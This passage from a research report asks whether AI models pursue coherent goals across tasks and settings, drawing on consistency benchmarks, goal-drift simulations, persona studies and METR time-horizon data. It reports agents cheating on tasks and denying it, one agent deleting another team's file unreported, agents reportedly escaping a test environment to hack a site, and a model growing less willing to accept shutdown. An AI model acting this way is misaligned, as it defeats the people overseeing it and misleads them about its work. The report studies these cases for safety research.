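| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 65 | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Low | 14 | 57.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Highest | 382 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Highest | 204 | 98.3% | 92.4% |

At low effort, the newer model was much less consistent on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but it also used about a fifth as many reasoning tokens. At the highest effort, it did better than its predecessor. The same thing happened between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol. Consistency on these tasks fell from 84.7% to 57.2% at low effort and rose from 93.3% to 96.0% at the highest. The default behaviour changed, much as GPT-4's did in 2023. The newer models skip steps they need, but a different setting restores them.

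### Ability and reliability

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average consistency was only 85.8%. Part of that gap arises because a small chance of error builds up over 16 answers. If a model were right 96.9% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 right only 60% of the time. The models did much better because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

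Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model failed on every attempt, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Variation between attempts was much smaller in the strongest models, the opposite of what we would expect if capability made models more erratic. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.9% chance of getting a question right at least once in four attempts and a 97.5% chance of getting it right all four times, so when it failed a question, it usually failed every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%.

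Most of the remaining mistakes have little to do with goals. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, and extra reasoning helped little with these. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise, much as o3 did with the famous paradoxes. Safety systems, which trade some usefulness for caution, also blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's responses to these harmless questions, which lowered its consistency from 67.4% to 63.0%.

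People also make mistakes on these questions. The researchers gave the first question in each set to four people, and 90.8% of the answers were right, a lower rate than the best models achieved on a single try. The researchers didn't ask people to answer each question several times, so they couldn't measure human consistency.

Reliability has improved quickly, with consistency rising from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers chose questions that certain older models got wrong, which makes those models look worse than they are, but GPT-5.6 Sol was not one of them. Peak ability has also risen, and in November 2026 AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These results are hard to reconcile with a general loss of focus, because newer models solve harder problems and also make fewer careless mistakes on easy ones.

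## Do models keep the same goals across contexts and long tasks?

A model that answers short questions reliably may still neglect its goal halfway through a long task, or act like a different character in a new setting.

### Telling low effort from low ability

Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness by giving models tasks in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. Averaging nine readings of an 8 cm block would cut the typical error from 0.8 cm to about 0.27 cm.

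In a separate test, the model only has to report the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then estimate the full-ability score by simulating the tower task 10,000 times. Each time, they add some of these errors to the true heights and pick the two blocks that look tallest.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 7 and 8 cm tall. With errors of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, they look 6.3, 6.8 and 8.1 cm tall, so the simulation picks the right two and the tower is 15 cm. With errors of +0.8, −0.4 and +0.1, the shortest block looks taller than the middle one, and the tower is only 14 cm. If the first result occurs 80% of the time and the second 20%, full use of the model's ability would give an average of 14.8 cm. Choosing two blocks at random gives 14 cm. If the model's real towers average 14.4 cm, its goal-directedness is

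(14.4 − 14) / (14.8 − 14) = 0.5.

In a second task, the model is given the block heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also has to build the towers, while the simulation replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts with a passage from Wikipedia. The fourth task combines all of this with measuring the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most did not use their full ability, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring the blocks was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and continued without taking them.

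Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They were also among the newest models, but GPT-4o did worse even though the version tested was only three months older than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly when that was its only task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the towers. The companies don't publish the sizes of these models, so the results can't show whether size had an effect.

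The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they still fell short of its full ability. A model with a low score may still have goals. Developers may also train models to keep answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early could be putting those aims first.

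### A map inside the model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B as it finds its way through mazes drawn in text. The model made more wrong moves in larger and denser mazes, but rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference.

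The researchers then trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that looks aimless may therefore be sensible given the model's inaccurate map.

The model was also easily distracted. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. But when the key did open a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. The study covers only one model, so it can't show whether newer or larger models are less easily distracted.

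### Drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift is movement away from an assigned goal during a long task or conversation. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then used news articles and emails to push it towards the other goal without ordering it to switch. The main score is how much less of its budget the model puts into stocks that suit its goal than it does in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2.

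When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift over 30 trading quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to cut emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit, with scores above 0.9. Firmer instructions, which told the models to ignore the competing goal completely, nearly eliminated the drift, and the same two models improved the most in relative terms. Their greater drift under the looser instructions may therefore not mean that capability makes goals less stable. They may have treated the emails as good reasons to reconsider a loosely worded goal, as a human manager might.

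In a harder test, the models had to pursue profit for up to 64 quarters as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after switching back, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few old ones it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones.

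Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with one repeated token, keeping the total length the same, most models drifted much less, so length alone does not explain the drift. When they replaced the models' earlier actions with random text, drift increased with the amount of text. They conclude that models tend to copy the pattern of their own past behaviour. The second experiment is only weak evidence for this, because a model that copies gibberish can't trade and gets the maximum drift score whatever its goal, and because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

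### Inheriting another model's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. The comparison probably exaggerates the progress, because the instructions were firm, and even the older models had drifted little under firm instructions.

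The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for ten quarters. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-235B continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the hardest version, where GPT-4o mini had also gone through a 32-quarter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters.

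Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but did not sell the old stocks. When all the money is invested, the study's drift score equals the share of the fund in the wrong stocks. If a model inherits $8 million in the wrong stocks and puts $2 million a quarter into the right ones, its drift score after four quarters is still 0.5, although every new purchase was right. This is still a failure, because the instructions told the models to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, but a model can fail in this way without having changed its goal.

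Models that followed their instructions in one test did not always follow them in another. When the researchers rewrote the instructions partway through a run, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while the Gemini models switched at once. But when a user's message contradicted the instructions, the Gemini models usually followed the user. Only the two GPT-5 models did well on all of these tests.

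Menon and colleagues also had models order the queue in an emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first. Deaths in the queue and messages from administrators added pressure to treat the sickest first. Most newer models kept following the instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did so less consistently. A model that drifts here may be holding to a more basic value than the one in its instructions. Goal drift therefore measures obedience to an assignment, which isn't always the same as coherence.

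### Character in different settings

An early study found that models' values were more stable across conversations after post-training and in larger models. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave 21 models a questionnaire about values after short conversations on topics such as chess and grammar, then measured how well each model's ranking of ten values after one conversation matched its ranking after another. Every fine-tuned model was more stable than its base version. For Llama 2 70B, the average correlation was 0.17 for the base model and 0.47 for the chat version. Among the Qwen base models, it rose from 0.18 at 7 billion parameters to 0.73 in the largest. However, when models played assigned characters, their values became less stable as conversations grew longer.

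Stronger changes of setting have larger effects. *PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave a standard personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks (software that lets a model act in several steps). Their scores hardly varied when the questionnaire was repeated in neutral conditions. The researchers then told the models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar, or had just been through one of six life events, such as losing a job. When GPT-4o-mini was told it had just been through a divorce, its score for extraversion fell by 10.3 points on a scale that goes up to 60, and its score for neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, rose by 11.6.

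These shifts may have little to do with unstable goals, since a model told it has just divorced may answer as a divorced person would. The paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Yu and colleagues describe changes of more than 12 points in three of Claude Sonnet 4's traits after a divorce, but their table lists an average change of 0.071, the smallest of the six events for that model. Rises and falls that cancel out might explain the difference.

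The software around a model can matter more than the model itself. In several locations, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points when the model ran alone, but by almost 20 when it ran inside the AutoGen framework.

### Long working sessions

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used three real sessions of people working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The longest had 9,643 turns, and the other two involved writing and document work. At various points, the researchers copied the conversation, asked a side question in the copy, such as "What's your favorite programming language?", and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the session.

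An AI judge scored each answer from 0, for a confident personal claim, to 3, for a typical assistant's answer, such as saying it has no preferences. Drift was the average score after meaningless filler text minus the average after session text of the same length. It was at least 0.30 in 17 of the 23 models. Neither a model's developer nor its use of reasoning predicted drift well. Among Anthropic's models alone, drift ranged from −0.05 to 0.83.

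This probably doesn't measure the effect of a long task. Ding and colleagues report that the session text was about 30,000 characters long, far too short for thousands of turns, so the models apparently read only part of a session. Some models had already drifted by the first turn. Models from other companies were also reading a session that another model had produced, much as in the tests of inherited drift. Finally, the drift that Ding and colleagues measured was in style, and a model that names Python as its favourite language may still pursue the user's goal as steadily as before.

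Some of the effects did change how the models performed tasks. When asked for a single command without explanation, four Anthropic models often added explanations after reading the session text, and their answers became at least ten times as long. But when three models were continuing a programming task with tools, their next step was more accurate after text from a Claude session than after text from a GPT session. A reminder of about 80 tokens that stated the model's role and showed a correctly formatted answer brought nearly all the models back to the typical assistant style. It also raised scores in models that had not drifted, so it may simply make any model follow instructions more closely.

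### One reassuring character

Comparisons between successive models suggest that their characters have become narrower. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) repeatedly told models to adopt one of two traits without revealing their choice. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. The researchers ranked 144 traits by how often each model favoured them, using more than 10,000 tests per model. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th, "patient" rose from 79th to 17th, and "structured" rose from ninth to first. The two models probably share a base model, so most of the change likely comes from later training.

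A change between versions doesn't make either version less coherent. GPT-5.1 had the most decisive preferences of the nine models in the main comparison. Its ratings of creative traits averaged 757, where 1,000 is neutral. On the usual scale for such ratings, it would choose a neutral trait over a typical creative one about 80% of the time. Models from different developers ranked the traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.76, and agreed most about the traits they favoured most.

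In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) found a similar narrowing in personal advice. They took 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit and compared the human replies with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. An AI judge sorted the replies into five approaches, including supportive reassurance, constructive challenge and neutral practical help. Humans offered reassurance in 46.2% of replies, and the three models in 91.3% to 99.8%. The effective number of approaches, calculated with the same formula as Chawla and colleagues' count of rankings, was 3.87 for humans and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models.

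To see where the habit comes from, Kumar and colleagues examined Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training.

| Stage of training | Reassuring replies |
|---|---|
| Base model | 26.9% |
| After imitating example answers | 70.2% |
| After learning from comparisons between answers | 78.2% |
| Finished model | 74.0% |

Most of the rise came from imitating examples, and comparisons added only eight points. This is evidence against subjective ratings being the main cause of the habit, at least in this model. The increase appeared with all three AI judges the researchers used, but a fall in the overall variety of approaches appeared with only one.

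A model can also have a consistent style without pursuing a consistent goal. An adviser whose only aim was to help would comfort one person and challenge another, so a model that reassures everyone may be neglecting that aim. Varied replies don't show that a model is pursuing it either. When Kumar and colleagues trained Olmo to imitate the human replies, it used as wide a range of approaches as people do, but its challenges were often cynical. Human raters ranked the imitating versions above the original only about a quarter of the time.

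### Cheating for a score

An agent that cheats may care too little about what the user wants, or it may be very determined to get a high score. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its measures is how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

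The rates below come from Gray Swan's page and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
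| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Such large differences between leading models suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train them and doesn't follow automatically from capability. The averages don't show whether a model cheats consistently. Gemini 3.8 Flash would score about 63% if it always cheated in 16 of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, which would suggest a settled policy. It would score about the same if it cheated in about five out of eight runs in every scenario, which would suggest an unsettled conflict between aims. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so results for separate scenarios could help distinguish these patterns.

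Telling a model not to cheat can test whether it misunderstood what the user wanted. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges, each with a hidden code to find, under three sets of instructions. Without a warning, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. When the instructions listed forbidden methods in detail and made automatic failure the penalty, the rate fell to 8.5%. Much of the cheating was therefore default behavior that clear instructions could change.

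The remaining cheating looks more like models pursuing the code regardless of the rules. Eight models still passed some challenges by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the methods shifted from web searches towards probing the systems that ran the test. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each had only one run per challenge under each set of instructions, so some of those increases could be chance.

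These results also show why a measure of goal-directedness has to specify the goal. Without a warning, the models passed 41.5% of challenges on average, but only 26.1% honestly. If they could have solved 50% honestly with full effort, and random actions would solve none, the same runs would give a goal-directedness of 0.83 for the goal of passing by any means, but 0.52 for the goal of solving the challenges honestly.

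Two other cases suggest that models were strongly pursuing a score. InternetUA reports that a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. That took far more sustained effort than a careless shortcut would. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. The denials are weaker evidence, since models can be poor at describing their own behaviour. A more direct test would give agents the same tasks with and without a visible score. If they cheated only when they could see a score, they were probably pursuing it.

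## Would greater capability make goals more coherent?

The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face kept working towards one result despite a series of obstacles. Some AI safety researchers expect the same of any sufficiently capable system. They argue that conflicting goals interfere with each other, so a system that notices this will resolve the conflict, and that developers or competition will also push it to do so. Any incoherence in the goals of today's models would then be temporary. Sceptics can accept that capable systems will finish long tasks and still doubt that the systems' goals will become coherent.

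### What inconsistent preferences cost

A money pump is a scheme in which a trader exploits circular preferences by charging for each swap. For example, an assistant that books hotels might prefer the Royal to the Grand, the Park to the Royal, and the Grand to the Park, and be willing to pay €2 to move a guest to a hotel it prefers. If the guest starts at the Grand, the assistant pays to move them to the Royal, then to the Park, then back to the Grand. The guest has the original room, and the budget is €6 smaller. Each further round would cost another €6.

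This is a reason to expect more coherent preferences only if the assistant cares about the money, keeps being offered the trades in the right order, and responds by changing its preferences. It could instead keep its circular preferences and refuse to change a booking twice. Opportunities for such trades may also be rare, since Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of random sets of three outcomes.

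But an agent can waste money even when no one is trying to swindle it. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, or $52 a year more than for the basic membership, and can't attend the classes.

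Coherence theorems make the link between consistency and goals precise. According to the best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent whose preferences meet four conditions, including completeness and transitivity, chooses as if it were maximizing its average utility, weighted by probability. But the theorem doesn't show that a capable agent will meet these conditions, and philosophers dispute whether one should.

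Completeness is the easiest to doubt. Suppose the assistant ranks neither the Grand nor a seaside guesthouse above the other. If it were indifferent, adding a €5 voucher to the Grand would make it prefer the Grand, but if it has no ranking, the voucher may change nothing. It might then swap the Grand with the voucher for the guesthouse, then swap the guesthouse for the Grand without the voucher, and lose €5. An assistant that never accepts an option worse than one it has already given up would refuse the second swap. It would avoid the loss without ranking the two hotels, although it would have to remember its earlier choices.

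Many people also violate independence, the condition that a part shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them. In the Allais paradox, they prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies

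0.11 × u($1 million) > 0.10 × u($5 million),

and the second implies the reverse. No set of utilities allows both, but some philosophers think the choices are reasonable caution.

### If any behaviour can count as coherent

Grace was answering a different objection, from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that twitches on the ground maximises its utility if it values making exactly those twitches at those moments. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump, because she wanted the trip. The hotel assistant might likewise enjoy changing hotels and consider €2 a fair price. So we can't predict what a system will do, or show that it will be dangerous, just from knowing that it maximises some utility function.

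Grace replies that this is a point about logic, while forecasts are about probability, and pressure towards coherence can make some behaviours more likely without making any impossible. She adds that a behaviour isn't coherent just because an outsider can explain it. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other are stuck because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably move once its couple settle their argument. Similarly, if the gym assistant really wants its owner to have both a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change, even if someone could explain what it did by supposing it has a taste for odd contracts.

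She also expects the change to be small and in a particular direction. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. Settling on one value means it wastes less, so it pursues much the same things more effectively.

An assistant with conflicting goals could serve both better by settling on a fixed compromise. Suppose it has €1,000 a month to spend on planting trees and repairing footpaths. If it changes its mind every week and loses €300 in cancellation fees, each cause gets €350 on average. If it keeps to an even split, each gets €500. The assistant would still have two goals, but it would no longer waste money switching between them.

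Grace cautions that an incentive to become coherent doesn't guarantee that a system will, and notes that after hundreds of thousands of years, humans still make the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox. The argument may not apply to a system that has habits but nothing like preferences, although its owners might still want to correct it. Her answer refutes the claim that coherence arguments predict nothing, but she doesn't estimate how quickly models would change.

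### Staying on course through long tasks

The argument from long tasks doesn't depend on a theorem. Large projects go wrong in ways that nobody planned for, and a system can finish them only if it keeps returning to the same target after each setback. In this sense, being good at long tasks is nearly the same ability as acting as if one wants something.

If a system stays on course with probability q at each setback, it gets through n setbacks with probability qⁿ. With q = 0.99, that is about 90% for ten setbacks but only 37% for 100. Raising the figure for 100 setbacks to 90% requires q = 0.999. In general, to get through ten times as many setbacks with the same probability, the system's chance of going off course at each one must be roughly ten times smaller.

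Developers have a commercial reason to make that cut. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra as a model that customers can delegate tasks to with more confidence. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra is more consistent on this test, but a model can consistently respect its limits without having a single set of goals.

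People want models to improve further. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

However, training can reward success on tasks without unifying a model's goals. A model might put thoroughness first when it writes code and speed first when it answers customers. It loses no reward while the two kinds of work stay separate. If 1% of its training tasks involve both, and the conflict reduces its reward on those by a fifth, its total reward falls by only 0.2%. A month-long project would mix the two much more often, so the pressure to unify its goals should grow as tasks get longer. This fits Mallen and Shlegeris's argument that varied tasks favour general motives.

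Some of the steadiness may also come from outside the model. An agent that rereads a written plan before each step can finish a project even if the model would stray from the goal without the plan. The system then behaves coherently, but the model itself may not have changed.

A system that reliably pursues a goal could still be pursuing one its developers never intended. It could become very good at getting around obstacles, and it might then treat an attempt to stop it as another obstacle.

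### Systems that examine their own goals

A capable system might also reconcile its goals by thinking about them. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes how this could begin during ordinary work. Suppose an agent finishes sorting product reviews into real and fake ones and asks itself why it was doing that. It needed to judge the product because a user asked it to. It might stop there, but if it asks why it does what users ask, no instruction gives the answer, and it has to infer one from its training.

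The model would then have a reason to set priorities. An agent that wants both to collect stamps and to make paperclips must decide how much effort to give each. If it realises that it might later abandon one of these goals by accident, it may also try to stop its future self from changing that decision. The post compares the change to a liquid becoming solid, because a model that once took on whatever goals users suggested now has firm beliefs about its own goals.

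To reconcile its goals, an agent has to notice that they conflict, identify them correctly, and remember its conclusions. Identifying them could be hard. The model that Weckauff and colleagues trained on insecure code rarely recognised its own harmful answers, and a system that misjudges its habits could reconcile goals it doesn't have. Reflection also takes effort that could go into learning about the world, and people who spend years examining their motives don't necessarily achieve more than other people.

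More coherent goals could still be bad. An agent might conclude that its main goal is to follow instructions, or that preventing harm matters most and justifies forcing people to be safe. To decide, it might imagine being in charge of the world, a situation very unlike those in its training.

As of September 2025, the post's author had found no experiment that directly tested the effects of reasoning about goals. The closest was a 2024 study of whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly from a subgoal to the larger goal it served. In a session with the author, Claude Opus 4.1 came up with the idea of preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals, but this was only one conversation, and a model that has the idea may not act on it. Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models' preferences more consistent in the ladder test, but with longer reasoning Claude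 Sonnet 4 became less willing to accept being shut down.

### One run or the whole model

A run is one continuous piece of work by a model, with its own instructions and record of events. All runs of a model share the same weights. Two rival supermarkets could each start a run of the same model and tell it to win the other's customers. Both runs might pursue their goals consistently for weeks, and each could score 1 for goal-directedness. Yet they would work against each other, and neither would show what goals the model pursues when nobody has given it one.

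The model might have a single goal, to follow instructions, or it might have no lasting goal and simply be good at pursuing whatever its context describes. These two models would behave alike during an assigned task but might differ afterwards. Of the two, only the model that valued following instructions for its own sake would have a reason to seek more of them, for example by asking for another job.

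The difference matters for safety because copies with a shared goal could work together. Suppose 1,000 copies each push the world one unit in one of two opposite directions. If they all push the same way, the world moves 1,000 units, but if each copy's direction depends on a coin toss, it typically moves only about 32, the square root of 1,000.

Most of the arguments for greater coherence apply more clearly to runs than to weights, because an agent avoids a money pump or finishes a project within a run. Training changes the weights, but if it scores each run on its own task, it does little to favor having the same goals in every run. Conclusions that an agent reaches by reflection are lost when the run ends unless the agent saves them or developers train on them. The distinction would matter less if agents worked for years with the same memory, since a single run could then contain most of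 what the system ever did.

### Intelligence multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein's survey associated greater intelligence with less coherence, which might suggest that very intelligent systems would be too disorganised to be dangerous. One response is to replace intelligence in arguments about AI risk with a product:

effective power = intelligence × coherence.

Suppose a system's power is its intelligence multiplied by its coherence, both measured on an invented scale. A system with an intelligence of 10 and a coherence of 0.9 has a power of 9, while one with an intelligence of 100 and a coherence of 0.3 has a power of 30. The second system is a third as coherent but more than three times as powerful.

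More generally, suppose coherence falls in proportion to intelligence raised to the power −k. Effective power is then proportional to

intelligence^(1 − k).

If k is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in intelligence cuts coherence to a tenth but still raises power tenfold. Power falls only if k is greater than 1. Sohl-Dickstein's raters ranked entities without saying how far apart they were, so we can't estimate k from his survey.

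The measure of goal-directedness by Everitt and colleagues gives the product real units on a single task. Rearranging their formula gives

actual gain over chance = goal-directedness × possible gain over chance.

The rail assistant could cut the average fare from €180 to €100, but its goal-directedness was 0.5, so it saved €40 of the possible €80. A stronger assistant that could find fares averaging €20 would save €48 of a possible €160 with a goal-directedness of only 0.3.

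Outside such a task, multiplying intelligence by coherence is a less reliable way to estimate power. Most intelligence tests measure what a system achieves, which already depends partly on its coherence, so the formula would count coherence twice. It also implies that a completely incoherent system has no power, which is true only of its power to reach a chosen target. A system that takes 100 steps of size 1 in the same direction moves 100 units, while one that takes 100 steps of size 20 in random directions typically ends up about 200 units away and causes more upheaval, though it isn't aiming at anything. After 10,000 steps, the steady system is 10,000 units away and the erratic one only about 2,000, so coherence matters more the longer a system acts.

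Risk can also rise with capability while coherence stays the same. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* points out that people will use more capable systems more widely, give them more access and let them work with less supervision.

### What the time-horizon results measure

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR runs each task six times and fits a curve that can be written as

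P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the expert's time, h is the horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, for example, the model should complete half of 40-hour tasks and 80% of ten-hour tasks.

GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year.

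These results are good evidence that models are getting better at keeping to a goal. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault, so a model has to remember what it has tried and keep returning to the same aim. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a long task. But the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people and take fewer actions, so a task that takes a person a week may give a model far fewer chances to lose track of its goal.

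On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the model succeeds or fails at random.

The trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The human times in the November update are also mostly estimates.

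The same proportional increase in task length represents more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

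Models are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from a year earlier, when it rated every model "clearly below the bar".

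The gap may be larger in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at 80% reliability and found that estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Faisal puts the real-work horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The exact ratios depend on how Naam converted general capability scores into time horizons. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that models lose track of their goals in real work, because they may also lack background knowledge or misunderstand what a colleague wants.

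Success on METR's tasks doesn't show that a model was pursuing the goal it was given. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs that involved cheating.

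METR specifies the goal of every task, so a long horizon, even one achieved honestly, shows that a model can pursue an assigned goal but not which goals it would choose for itself or whether it would choose the same ones in another run. METR (2026) says it did not try to assess the model's alignment in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5.

The trend also fits poorly with the idea that greater capability would reverse an earlier decline in coherence. METR's records go back to models from 2019, and the horizon has grown roughly exponentially since then. On this measure, coherence within a run has probably been rising the whole time.

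### What each side predicts for the next models

Those who expect capability to unify goals and those who expect only steadier runs make some of the same predictions.

| Observation in the next generation | If capability unifies a model's goals | If training only makes runs steadier |
|---|---|---|
| Long assigned tasks | Models complete longer ones | Models complete longer ones |
| Choices unrelated to the assigned task | Runs with different jobs increasingly choose alike | Choices still depend on the job and setting |
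| Instructions that reverse the assigned goal | Models resist more often when the new goal conflicts with their own | Models switch to the new goal |
| Agents that review their goals and remember the result | Agents reach similar priorities and keep them | Priorities differ between agents or change with the next context |

Longer time horizons can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect them. Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced models will fail erratically, which is compatible with longer horizons because a model could finish more tasks and still have scattered failures on the hardest ones.

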